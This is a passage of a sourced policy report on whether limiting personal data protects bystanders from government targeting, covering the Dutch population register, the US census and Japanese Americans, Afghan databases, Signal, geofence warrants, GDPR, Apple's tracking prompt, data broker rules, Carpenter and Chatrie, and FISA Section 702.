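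An agency that nobody punishes for wrongful arrests could easily tolerate a drop in precision from 90% to 60%, because its officers would make 1.7 arrests for each correct one instead of 1.1. At 1% precision, they would make 100, and even a careless agency would probably give up. A moderate loss of data may therefore be the most dangerous for bystanders, because it leaves a list that is inaccurate but still usable. Rules that remove a little detail from every record are more likely to have this effect than rules that delete whole records or prevent their creation.

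Replacing a missing address with an old one removes the benefit. Officers stay away when they have no address, but may raid the current resident's home if they have an old one. If a company no longer needs an address, deleting it is safer than keeping it without updating it.

Supporters of more collection can argue from the same table that detailed records protect the innocent. This argument is strong when the people sought are planning attacks and the agency would act anyway. It is much weaker when they are government critics or members of a religious minority, because the 9,000 "correct" names should not be on the list either. With a fixed quota, more data replaces 3,000 bystanders on the list with 3,000 more intended targets.

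## What happened when the data was missing or destroyed?

Missing records usually slowed targeters down and let some people escape, but seldom stopped them. Occupiers ordered new registrations, police turned to other companies for data, and officials often found that someone had kept a copy. None of the cases isolates the effect of missing records, because the places with fewer records also had different rulers, police forces and hiding places. The wartime cases are the most informative, since historians have counted who survived. For phone data, we know what a company could no longer hand over, but rarely which investigations failed because of it.

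### The Dutch register

Before Germany invaded in 1940, the Netherlands had completed a population register meant to follow every resident "from cradle to grave". In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Hardly anyone refused, and 160,820 people registered, of whom the Nazis classed 140,001 as Jewish. Clerks copied the details onto cards, and one set went to the German office that selected people for deportation.

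Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, gives these figures:

| Place | Jewish population | Share who survived |
|---|---|---|
| France | about 320,000 | 75% |
| Belgium | about 66,000 | 60% |
| Netherlands | about 140,000 | 27% |
| Enschede (Netherlands) | 1,264 | 52% |
| Utrecht, city (Netherlands) | 1,908 | 46% |
| Amsterdam (Netherlands) | 77,252 | 25% |
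| Rotterdam (Netherlands) | 8,368 | 24% |
| Winschoten (Netherlands) | 430 | 12% |

Many historians have blamed the register for the gap between the Netherlands and its neighbors. Seltzer and Anderson (2001) argue in *The Dark Side of Numbers* that it played an important role in the capture of Dutch Jews. They add that refugees from Germany and other countries died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, probably because the refugees avoided registering. Croes's figures only partly support the claim about refugees. Jews who were neither Dutch nor German did survive at a higher rate than Dutch Jews, but German Jews did so only in Amsterdam, where some held posts on the Jewish Council and could delay the deportation of other German Jews.

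Belgium and France registered Jews too, so comparing them with the Netherlands does not show what happens without a list. Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden*, notes that every Belgian municipality cooperated. In France, Xavier Vallat, who ran anti-Jewish policy for the Vichy government, suspected that only about a tenth of Jews had failed to register. The three countries also differed in many other ways. Committed Nazis ran the civilian administration in the Netherlands, while the army governed Belgium and occupied France. Vichy resisted deporting French-born Jews. The Netherlands had few forests to hide in, and the Belgian roundups were so violent from the start that many people went into hiding early.

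Croes and Tammes had earlier compared Jewish survival rates within the Netherlands, where registration was the same everywhere. They matched old municipal lists of Jewish residents against a book of the dead, using birth dates and the first two letters of names. They found a survival rate of 29.6% across 306 municipalities, slightly above the true national rate because a single typing error could make a victim look like a survivor.

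Croes concludes that the register cannot explain the low Dutch survival rate, since survival varied so widely under one system of registration. This goes too far, because a system that was the same everywhere could have lowered survival in both Enschede and Winschoten, even though it can't explain the difference between them. His figures do refute the idea that everyone on the list was doomed.

Croes suspects that the hunt for people in hiding mattered more. The police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of roughly 28,000 Jews who hid in the Netherlands, compared with at most 8,240 of about 30,000 in Belgium. In Amsterdam, 54 Dutch bounty hunters caught about 8,370 Jews, some of whom were in hiding. The register gave the Germans an address, which was useful only until the person left it. From September 1942, about half of the Amsterdam Jews ordered to report for transport did not appear.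 In the province of Limburg, the historian Herman van Rens found that more than half of Jews went into hiding when they had some warning, even only 24 hours, according to JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014).

Tammes compared 21 countries and areas and found that registration by itself had no significant effect on the share of Jews killed. A comparison of 21 cases could easily miss a moderate effect, so lists may still have helped. But the Nazis did not need them, since death rates were even higher in Eastern European countries with poorer registration. In the part of Greece that Bulgaria occupied, a survivor called the registration superfluous because everyone knew who was Jewish. In the Italian zone of France, SS men without lists seized men in the street and deported those who were circumcised, a test that would also have misidentified Muslim men.

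In Athens, the Italian authorities destroyed their lists of names when they withdrew in 1943. The Germans demanded a new list from the Jewish community, but Rabbi Elia Barzilai and other leaders refused to supply one. The SS general Jürgen Stroop then ordered Jews to register at the synagogue. In March 1944 the Germans deported Jews from the city. Destroying the lists delayed the Germans by some months and gave people a second chance to avoid registering.

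### Attacks on the registries

On March 27, 1943, nine members of a Dutch resistance group disguised themselves as policemen, overpowered the guards at the Amsterdam population registry and set it on fire. The group forged identity cards, which officials could expose by checking them against the register. Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* puts the loss at only 15% of the data. According to TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam*, many cards survived because they were tightly packed in their cabinets, but firefighters who sympathized with the group deliberately arrived late and used as much water as they could, ruining a few thousand more documents.

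The disorder probably helped more than the destruction. Nobody could use the archive for a long time, and civil servants in contact with the resistance used the chance to insert false entries. But trains had been leaving for the death camps for eight months by then, and the German police already had their own lists of Jewish residents from the municipalities. The Germans shot twelve people for their part in the attack.

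TracesOfWar's *Airraid on Kleykamp* recounts that in December 1943 the resistance asked London to bomb a building in The Hague where a government inspectorate kept another copy of the real data, which it could use to detect forged cards. Six British Mosquito bombers destroyed the building on April 11, 1944, killing 59 employees, including some who were secretly sabotaging the registry's work. According to the Anne Frank House, the loss of the documents made it much easier to forge cards and look after people in hiding. The raid came too late for most of the Jews who died, but people already in hiding could still benefit, including 200,000 to 300,000 men avoiding forced labor in Germany.

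In 1946 the Dutch government had the population cards marked "J" destroyed. Croes and Tammes could calculate survival rates only because many municipalities had kept copies of the lists they had sent to the German police. Seltzer and Anderson point out that population records have also served as evidence in prosecuting human rights abuses, so erasing them can protect the perpetrators as well as the victims.

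### René Carmille's delay

René Carmille, an army comptroller, founded France's wartime national statistics service. In 1941 he agreed to add the question "Are you of the Jewish race?" to a census of occupations in the unoccupied south, and promised Vallat to process the government's separate file on Jews with punched cards. Lévy (2020) argues in *Justice pour René Carmille* that both were decoys to protect a secret plan for remobilizing the French army. By this account, Carmille gave spoken orders to delay the work on about 110,000 forms. When the Gestapo arrested him in February 1944, his staff had not finished even an anonymous table of totals. He died in Dachau the following January.

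It is hard to say how many lives the delay saved. Carmille denied the regime a file that machines could search, but the information remained on the paper forms, and the Paris police constantly updated their own register of Jews. Survival also varied within France. La Vie des idées (2010) reviewed a study of the northern mining town of Lens, where the Germans and their helpers deported 47% of 991 Jews, against 25% nationally.

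Lévy admires Carmille, while Seltzer and Anderson count him among the statisticians who exposed vulnerable people by proposing huge new collections of data. Both views have some merit. Carmille seems to have sabotaged one use of the records, but his service also helped run a compulsory system for reporting changes of address, which recorded 4.4 million moves in 1942. The sabotage depended on one official and the people he could trust, and it would have been unnecessary if the information had never been collected.

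### The American census

US law in 1929 barred anyone outside the Census Bureau from seeing individual answers and forbade using them to a respondent's detriment. The law worked for a decade. Anderson and Seltzer's *Discussion* describes how J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, complained of the Census Bureau's absolute refusals, including one in a case involving a Japanese American. In 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed opening the records to investigators. The Census Bureau's director opposed the idea, partly because people might stop answering the census, and the government dropped it.

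The government forced that director to retire in 1941. His successor, J.C. Capt, campaigned to lift the protection, and Congress did so in March 1942 as part of the Second War Powers Act. The bureau also gave the army counts of Japanese Americans for areas as small as a city block. The counts contained no names, but the army could expel people without them. It expelled more than 110,000 people from the West Coast, largely by posting orders that told everyone of Japanese ancestry in an area to report. Officials wanted names mainly to find those who had not complied.

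For decades the Census Bureau denied having released information about individuals. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that Anderson and Seltzer then found memos in another department's files. In August 1943 the Treasury secretary had asked for the names of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the bureau supplied the list within seven days. The list gave each person's address, age, sex, citizenship and occupation, according to the Honolulu Advertiser. The official reason was a threat against President Roosevelt, made on a train 17 months earlier by a man who had since been hospitalized with schizophrenia. Seltzer thinks the quick reply suggests a well-established process for such requests, but the records show no such lists of Japanese Americans in other areas.

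Congress restored the protection in 1947. The rule had held under one director but failed under the next, and no new data had to be collected. If the 1940 census had not recorded race, the bureau could not have produced the counts or the list. The army would have had to rely on local police and neighbors, which would have been feasible in a few well-known districts but slower across three states.

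### The records left in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, nobody destroyed the records in time. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 and, as The Intercept reported, captured handheld scanners that American troops had used to record Afghans' fingerprints, irises and faces. MIT Technology Review described a potentially more dangerous system, the Afghan government's personnel and pay database. It held about half a million records on members of the army and police, with about 40 kinds of information on each person, including the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for the recruit.

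Officials had built the payroll database for a good reason, to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist. Even a strict minimization rule would therefore have left a list of soldiers. It could have removed the information about relatives and elders, which the payroll clerks didn't need, and the records of people who had left the service. The database had no policy for deleting those records.

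There is much less evidence of what the Taliban did with the data. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2022 that the Taliban controlled several of the systems. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan documented 218 extrajudicial killings of former officials and members of the security forces between the takeover and June 2023, but the count does not establish how the killers found them. Neighbors, informants and captured paper files could also identify a former policeman. A biometric record can still identify him after he moves to another city and changes his name, because his irises stay the same.

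Other copies of Afghan data had left the country by accident. In 2022 researchers from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought used American scanners on eBay. One still contained the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq.

### Signal's two dates

Signal, an encrypted messaging app run by an American non-profit, keeps almost no data about its users. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded information about two phone numbers. One had no account. For the other, Signal could supply only the time the account was created and the day it last connected. Signal gave much the same answer to a grand jury in California in 2021.

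WhatsApp encrypts messages with the same underlying method as Signal but keeps more metadata. An FBI guide that became public in 2021 lists what agents could get from each. With the right court order, WhatsApp could provide the contacts in a user's address book and report about every 15 minutes whom the user was messaging. Signal could provide only the dates when a user registered and last connected. Encryption protected message content in both apps, but only Signal kept too little data to reveal a user's network of contacts, which is what target generation mostly uses.

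Investigators got messages from phones instead. Prosecutors of the Oath Keepers, an American militia group whose members joined the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, quoted extensively from Signal messages on members' devices. One seized phone can expose a whole group's conversation, but someone has to obtain it first, which is practical when investigating a conspiracy but not when targeting a population. Tricking users into linking their accounts to an attacker's device also works on only one victim at a time. Google's security researchers reported in 2025 that hackers aligned with Russia had done this to Signal users, including Ukrainian soldiers.

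Governments can also press a company to change its design, which spares them from having to break its encryption. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to users' encrypted cloud backups. In response, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain.

### Google's location history

Until recently, American police could use a "geofence" warrant, the kind at issue in the Supreme Court's Chatrie ruling, to ask Google which phones were near a crime scene at a given time. To answer, Google had to search the stored movements of tens of millions of people who had turned on its location history feature. It received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020.

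In December 2023 Google announced that it would keep users' location history on their own phones, encrypt any backup and delete entries after three months by default. Once it had moved the data, Google no longer had a central store to search. The feature still serves its purpose of letting people see where they have been, which never required keeping everyone's journeys on Google's servers.

Google's change closed the most precise and convenient source of location data for police, but they can still search a particular suspect's phone. To find unknown people near a place, they can ask phone companies for a "tower dump", a list of every phone that connected to a given tower. Tower dumps are less precise, since a tower can serve an area several kilometers across, while Google could often place a phone within tens of meters. But they include customers who never turned on any location feature,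 so they can expose more bystanders than the geofence requests to Google that they replace. Police have also sent geofence requests to Uber and Snapchat, and can search advertising data with tools such as Fog Reveal.

### Covid contact tracing

Contact-tracing apps are a closer comparison, because governments built two designs at the same time for the same purpose. In both, phones exchanged short-lived codes over Bluetooth and stored the ones they received. In the centralized design, an infected person uploaded the codes they had collected, and a health authority worked out who the contacts were. In the on-device design that Apple and Google supported from 2020, an infected person uploaded only the keys to their own codes. Every other phone downloaded these keys and checked for a match itself, so the server never learned who had met whom.

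Singapore chose a centralized system, TraceTogether, and officials assured the public that they would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when nearly four in five residents were taking part, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the criminal procedure law. The police had already done so in a murder case, reportedly without learning anything useful. After the public objected, the government kept the power but passed a law limiting it to seven categories of serious crime.

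Germany had both kinds of app. Its official app used the on-device design, so there was no central record of contacts for the police to request. Luca, a private app that many German states paid for, recorded visitors' contact details at restaurants and events so that health offices could reach them. In late 2021, police in Mainz investigating a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant got a health office to retrieve the details of 21 guests through Luca, although the law allowed their use only for infection control. Prosecutors later apologized. The two apps did somewhat different jobs, and Luca replaced paper guest lists, which the police had also used. Still, the same police force, under the same law, could get names through Luca but not through the official app.

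With on-device tracing, health officials could not use the app's contact data to see where infections were spreading, or phone a contact who ignored an alert. The design still appears to have worked. England and Wales switched to it after their centralized app failed to detect many iPhones, and Wymant and colleagues estimated in Nature in 2021 that the new app had prevented several hundred thousand infections in about three months.

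## Have laws and platform rules reduced the data that can be bought?

Laws and platform rules have slightly reduced the data that can be bought, mostly where a company changed a default setting or stopped storing the data. Laws that require each person to opt out have reached few people. Court rulings on warrants have not stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. Few researchers have measured the supply of location data, so some of the best evidence comes from web tracking.

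### Europe's consent rule

Since the GDPR took effect in May 2018, websites in the EU have needed visitors' informed consent before letting outside companies track them. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2022) measures the effect on one such company, which predicts whether people browsing travel sites are about to buy and recognizes them by cookies, small files stored in the browser. It compares travel sites in five large European countries with sites in the United States, Canada and Russia between April and July 2018.

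The number of cookies the company saw in Europe fell by about 12.5%. The remaining visitors were 8% more trackable, meaning the company recognized the same visitor again more often. Its predictions got no worse. Advertising revenue dropped at first, but advertisers then bid more for the remaining visitors, and the overall loss was not statistically significant.

The researchers' preferred explanation is that privacy-conscious people had been adding noise to the data. Suppose a woman who blocks cookies visits a travel site on Monday and Tuesday and buys a ticket on Wednesday. The company records her as three different people, two of whom left without buying. A man who makes a similar Monday visit looks like the first of these, so the software underestimates his chance of buying. Once the woman can refuse tracking altogether, she no longer appears in the data and the software predicts his behavior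 better.

If that is right, some of the missing cookies belonged to the same people, and the company lost fewer than an eighth of its visitors. Refusing consent protected those who refused, but it also gave the company cleaner data on everyone else. A target list generated from such data would be shorter but no less accurate.

The study covers one company over a few weeks when many websites had not yet complied. A broader study by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, which followed the outside companies whose code runs on more than 27,000 leading websites, suggests that the early effect did not last. In the week after the law took effect, sites cut their use of these companies by 15% for European visitors and were more likely to keep the biggest ones, including Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018.

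Brokers have also continued to receive phone location data. German journalists, for example, obtained a free sample of 3.6 billion points. Much phone location data passes through ad auctions, which still rely on a consent system that Belgium's regulator found unlawful in 2022. The regulator fined the trade body behind the system €250,000.

### What the GDPR leaves out

The GDPR does not cover national security, which remains the responsibility of individual EU countries, so an intelligence service that buys location records may have no obligations under it. The GDPR also lets governments restrict people's rights for defense and public safety. Police forces follow a separate directive, which requires only that the data they hold be "not excessive".

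Apps and brokers that sell personal data still have to obey EU data protection law, so its national security exemption would matter less if regulators stopped the sellers. The EU's top court has also limited the exemption. It ruled in 2020 that EU law applies when a government orders phone companies to hand over customers' data in bulk, even for national security.

A change that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 could make the GDPR harder to apply to data sellers. Under the new wording, information would not be personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient can. An advertising firm that holds only advertising IDs and coordinates could then argue that the law does not apply to it, even if an agency that buys the records could match them to names. The Commission presented the change as clarifying a ruling of the EU's top court, and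 it would spare companies some duties over data they can't link to anyone. The EDPB accepts that the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another, but in February 2026 it urged lawmakers not to adopt the new wording.

A broker with three months of one phone's movements could probably not use this defense, because the movements show where the owner lives, which makes the owner easy to identify. But the regulator would have to prove that each company in the chain could identify the owner, and a company that sees only one position at a time might still be able to use the defense.

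### Apple's prompt

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the app receives a row of zeros instead of the advertising ID. Previously, apps could read the ID unless the user had turned off access in settings.

Industry estimates of how many people agree to tracking range from about a quarter to a half, depending on which apps are counted and how. Even at the higher figure, far more people refuse than in the GDPR study, probably because Apple asks everyone a short question and counts no answer as a refusal. Meta told investors in February 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion in sales that year. Meta had reason to blame someone else for bad results, but its shares fell by a quarter the next day, so investors took the warning seriously.

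Apple's tracking prompt mainly makes it harder for a broker to link data from different apps on the same phone, such as a weather app and a dating app. The weather app can still collect coordinates if the user has let it use her location, and Apple still gives each developer an identifier that works across that developer's own apps. A company whose code is inside the weather app can therefore still assemble a trail of her locations from that app alone, and her home and workplace would be easy to find in it.

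Companies have also found substitutes for the missing ID. They can match people by email address, or by "fingerprinting", which combines details such as the phone's model, language and internet address until few other phones match. Apple forbids fingerprinting. Kollnig and colleagues compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change and reported in 2022 that the amount of tracking code was about the same. They also found several apps using a Chinese analytics company's servers to compute a shared identifier.

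Apple could drop its tracking prompt. France's competition authority fined it €150 million in March 2025 for introducing the prompt in a way that disadvantaged smaller publishers, and Apple later warned that it might have to withdraw the feature in Europe. Android users can delete their advertising ID, but they have to look for the setting. In 2025, Google ended its project to develop replacements for the ID.

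The US military has been slow to turn off the advertising ID even on phones it owns. In April 2026 it was still testing a way to do so, more than five years after the National Security Agency advised users to limit ad tracking. The Pentagon controls those phones' settings and knows that adversaries buy location data. Ordinary phone owners have less control and less reason to worry, so the ID will probably stay on for most of them unless Google or Apple turns it off.

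### Orders against brokers

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its power over unfair and deceptive business practices to pursue location brokers one at a time. In January 2024 it announced orders against X-Mode, whose code had been in the prayer app Muslim Pro, and InMarket, which sorted people into advertising categories by where they had been. In December 2024 it announced orders against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. The orders restrict data about visits to places such as clinics and religious buildings and require the companies to check that people consented. Much of the data comes from advertising auctions, and the Mobilewalla order also bars the company from collecting data there for any purpose other than taking part in the auctions.

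The FTC's order against Gravy has an exception for national security and law enforcement, and Gravy's subsidiary Venntel sold location data to federal agencies. A few weeks after the FTC announced the order, a hacker published a sample of location records taken from Gravy. A ban on selling data does not prevent its theft while the company still holds it.

These measures have not visibly reduced the supply of data to government. ICE contracted for Webloc after all four orders. The orders cover only four companies, while California alone has registered more than 650 data brokers, although not all of them sell locations.

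A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 bars all American companies from selling bulk personal data to buyers linked to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. For precise location, "bulk" means data from more than 1,000 US devices within a year, but the ban covers any amount of location data from around certain government sites. Companies that sell to other foreign buyers must make them promise not to resell the data to those six countries. The rule applies even if names have been removed, so the government does not treat anonymization as enough protection against these buyers, although its own agencies buy records that sellers describe as anonymous.

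The rule relies on the seller knowing who the buyer is, but a hostile intelligence service can buy the data or join the auctions through a company in a friendly country. The rule had been in force for a year when Central Command confirmed reports of adversaries exploiting commercial location data. Some of those reports may be older than the rule, so they don't prove that it failed, but nothing published shows that it has worked.

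### The phone companies' fines

American phone companies used to give middlemen access to customers' live locations, which the middlemen resold. Bounty hunters and "even a rogue sheriff" used the data to track people, according to Public Knowledge, a consumer group quoted by Techdirt. After The New York Times exposed the trade in 2018, the companies promised to end these arrangements, and they had largely done so by the following year.

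The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, did not fine the carriers until 2024, when it ordered T-Mobile to pay $91 million, AT&T $57 million and Verizon $48 million. The companies argued that the agency had violated their right to a jury trial, and one appeals court agreed. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* explains that two other appeals courts disagreed because a company that refuses to pay can get a new trial if the Justice Department sues to collect. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC on June 4, 2026.

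The ruling preserves the agency's ability to punish phone companies, but Techdirt expects that collecting the fines could take years and that they will amount to a fraction of what the companies earned. Bad publicity ended the sales, but the three companies were household names with millions of customers who could leave. Most data brokers have no customers among the people they track, and few of those people could name a broker.

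### California's single request

For several years, Californians have had a legal right to make companies delete their data, but they had to ask each company separately. Close to 150 brokers, about a quarter of those on the state's register, reported receiving no deletion requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026).

California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened in January 2026 and sends one request to every registered broker. A Californian enters details such as an email address and phone number, and the system scrambles each into a code. *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from the state privacy regulator CalPrivacy, explains that since August 1 brokers have had to download these codes, scramble their own records in the same way and compare the two. They then have 45 days to delete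 any match. A broker that later reacquires the person's data must delete it again, and it may not sell new information about anyone who has made a request, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*.

Early results are good for people who signed up for DROP. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that by early October, 99% of them had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers. These figures are self-reported by the brokers. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that brokers have been filing false or mistaken registration details, which are supposed to include whether they sold data to the federal government, the police or a foreign adversary.

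Just over 550,000 people had signed up for California's DROP platform, about 1.4% of the state's 39 million residents. Sign-ups have also slowed. PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* implies about 30,000 a week at the start, and the later total implies about 10,000 a week since. At that rate, reaching 5% of the population would take almost three more years. Removing these people's data would make little difference to a targeter searching the whole state, although it matters a lot to a woman hiding from a violent former husband.

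The system is also particularly weak on location data. A broker whose records contain only advertising IDs and coordinates has no email address or phone number to match, so it can find a person's records only if she has entered her phone's advertising ID, which is optional. People who leave it out may see many confirmed deletions while records of their movements remain for sale.

DROP does not cover data that people gave directly to a company, so a weather app can keep its own copy. Information from public records is also exempt, and such records can link a location trail to a name.

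A broker that ignored all 550,000 requests would owe $110 million a day in penalties, at $200 per request per day. The fines made public so far are much smaller and concern registration. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia company agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late. Enforcement may still have brought more brokers onto the register, which grew from 459 in spring 2025 to more than 650 in October 2026. Many of the added brokers were probably already in business but unregistered.

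### States that ban the sale or the purchase

California relies on people to ask. Other states have banned some practices for everyone, which should affect far more people.

| State | What the law does | In force | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Limits collection to what the requested product needs, and bans selling sensitive data, including precise location | October 2025, for data handled from April 2026 | Collection that the product does need, and government agencies' own records |
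| Oregon | Bans selling precise location | January 2026 | Collecting it, and selling less precise positions |
| Montana | Bars state and local agencies from buying sensitive data, including precise location, when they would need a warrant or similar order to demand it | October 2025 | Purchases by federal agencies, companies and foreign governments |

Maryland and Oregon both define a location as precise if it places someone within 1,750 feet, about 530 meters. A broker could comply by blurring each position slightly beyond that. The blurred trail could still be unique to one person, but it would give an officer her neighborhood instead of her address, unless he could match the trail to another source.

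Maryland's rule comes closer than any other state's to real minimization by companies, because a company can no longer justify selling location data by disclosing the sale in its privacy policy. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the privacy law itself, and until April 2027 the office can give a company at least 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The law is too new for anyone to have compared data from before and after it took effect, as Aridor and colleagues did for the GDPR.

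### Carpenter and Chatrie

American courts have approached the problem through the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. They long held that people could not expect privacy in information they had given to a company, a rule called the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this doctrine to phone location records, which show a phone's position about 100 times a day. It ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of these records from a phone company.

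On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court extended this to shorter periods and to data collected by apps in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union had obtained a geofence warrant for Google's location histories. Google first supplied nameless data on every phone within 150 meters during the hour around the robbery. The police narrowed the list, received more data on the remaining phones, and then asked for names. Google gave them three, including Okello Chatrie's.

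The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the feature on. Six justices disagreed. The majority noted that Google recorded a phone's position roughly every two minutes, to within about 20 meters, and that it repeatedly prompted users to turn on the feature without telling them how much it would record. Justice Alito dissented, partly because customers have to opt in. He also predicted that the ruling would not help Chatrie, since the police had relied on a warrant in good faith. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) makes the same prediction.

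By then Google could no longer answer such warrants, because it had moved the histories onto users' own phones in July 2025. Google's decision therefore protected the people in its database more than the court's ruling did. The ruling matters for the many apps that still keep locations on their servers. NC Criminal Law cites Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long it can keep them. Police who want those records will now normally need a warrant.

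The court in *Chatrie* did not decide what makes a geofence warrant valid. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) describes two standards that lower courts might adopt. If police had to show probable cause that every person in the area committed the crime, almost no geofence warrant would be lawful. If they had to show only that everyone there was a suspect or a witness, they could still list everyone at a protest where someone broke a window.

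### Why agencies say they may still buy

Both cases concerned data that the government forced a company to hand over. Courts have still not decided whether buying the same data is a search, as Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out. Agencies decide for themselves. Tokson's *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024) found that some officials thought the Fourth Amendment restricted purchases, but most had concluded that buying was a valid way around it.

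Agencies that buy location data mainly argue, as Senator Cotton does, that the government may buy what anyone else can buy. *Laundering Data* (Rahbar, 2022) argues that these purchases still violate *Carpenter*. ICE has also argued that its data raises no constitutional problem because it is tied to advertising IDs instead of phone numbers. That claim is weak, since an agency that buys the data to find people intends to identify them.

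Laperruque and Ringrose argue that the *Chatrie* ruling undermines the rest of the agencies' case. If people keep their privacy from the police when they use an ordinary app, it should not matter whether the police paid for the data. People know even less about sales to brokers than they knew about Google's location feature. This seems the stronger reading of the two rulings, but courts can't adopt it until someone brings a case. Agencies rarely reveal that they used purchased data, so few defendants can challenge it, and the *Chatrie* warrant was seven years old when the Supreme Court ruled on it. In the meantime, the ruling may make purchases more attractive, because it added a warrant requirement for demanding location data but not for buying it.

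### Congress and the data broker loophole

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would require agencies to get a court order for data they now buy from brokers. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. Two later bills, the Government Surveillance Reform Act and the SAFE Act, include similar limits. According to the Congressional Record, a senator supporting the SAFE Act said the Department of Homeland Security had reportedly used purchased data to track protesters in real time.

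Supporters have tried to attach these limits to a law the government badly wants renewed, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies also collect Americans' messages with those foreigners, which the FBI can search without a warrant. In 2024, an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, according to POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*.

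In 2026 the Senate blocked a three-year extension of Section 702 that the House had passed, and Congress extended the law by 45 days instead. In early June seven Republican senators and nearly all the Democrats blocked another three-year extension. The Democrats were protesting President Trump's choice of acting intelligence director, according to the Washington Examiner's *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up* (2026). A last attempt failed in the House on June 11, when 19 Republicans joined 199 Democrats in opposing it, as Free Press' *House Blocks Extension of Section 702 Spying Powers* (2026) reports. The law lapsed the next day.

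The lapse of FISA Section 702 has not reduced the data collected. Collection depends on yearly approvals from a secret court, and the Brennan Center calculates that the latest, from March 2026, lasts until March 17, 2027. Companies still have to comply. US agencies had 349,823 foreign targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

In November, intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger American lives. Some members want to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, argues that this would avoid the reforms that the incoming Democratic majority is likely to demand. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) describes a letter from 27 groups opposing the plan. The groups want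 to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages and end purchases from brokers. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defense bill.

Even the full set of reforms would mainly protect Americans. The warrant rule would not cover searches for foreigners' messages, and a ban on federal purchases would leave the records on sale to everyone else.

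### Would stricter rules harm useful AI?

Industry objects to Maryland's approach, arguing that nobody can tell in advance which data a useful AI system will need. For example, a fitness app's developer might discover that heart rates and walking routes together give early warning of heart disease. No customer would have asked for a warning system when the app collected the data. Maryland allows companies to use sensitive data, including health data and precise location, only where it is strictly necessary for what the customer asked for, even if the customer consents to other uses. The developer might therefore never be able to build the system.

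Companies also argue that large and varied datasets make AI fairer. They say a model trained on data from few older women will work badly for them, and the developer can't measure the problem without knowing which users are older women. Privacy rules can also hurt small firms. Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new apps. Some of those apps may have existed mainly to collect data, but probably not all.

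AI Now and other supporters of strict rules reply that flexible rules have already been tried, with broadly defined purposes and uneven enforcement. The web-tracking evidence partly supports this, since websites' early cutbacks in tracking faded within months. It also suggests that companies can manage with less data, because the travel company in Aridor and colleagues' study lost an eighth of its cookies but still predicted purchases as well as before.

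The two sides are partly arguing about different data. Bans on selling location data, such as Oregon's, still let the fitness company train a model on its own customers' records. The heart disease example is therefore not an argument against those bans, though it is a good one against Maryland's stricter limit on what a company may do with data it already holds. But an agency could also use a store of heart rates and walking routes to learn where each customer lives and who is ill. If the developer could train the model on customers' own phones, it might be able to build the warning system without creating that store.

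## Would limits on use work better than limits on collection?

Limits on use keep more of the benefits of data than limits on collection do, and they are the only way to protect records that a government can't do without, such as patients' addresses. They have worked best when an outside body could see what the user was doing and had the power to stop it. They have achieved much less as terms in a software company's contract. In 2026 the Pentagon made deals with eight companies and blacklisted another that insisted on two such terms.

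### The case for regulating use

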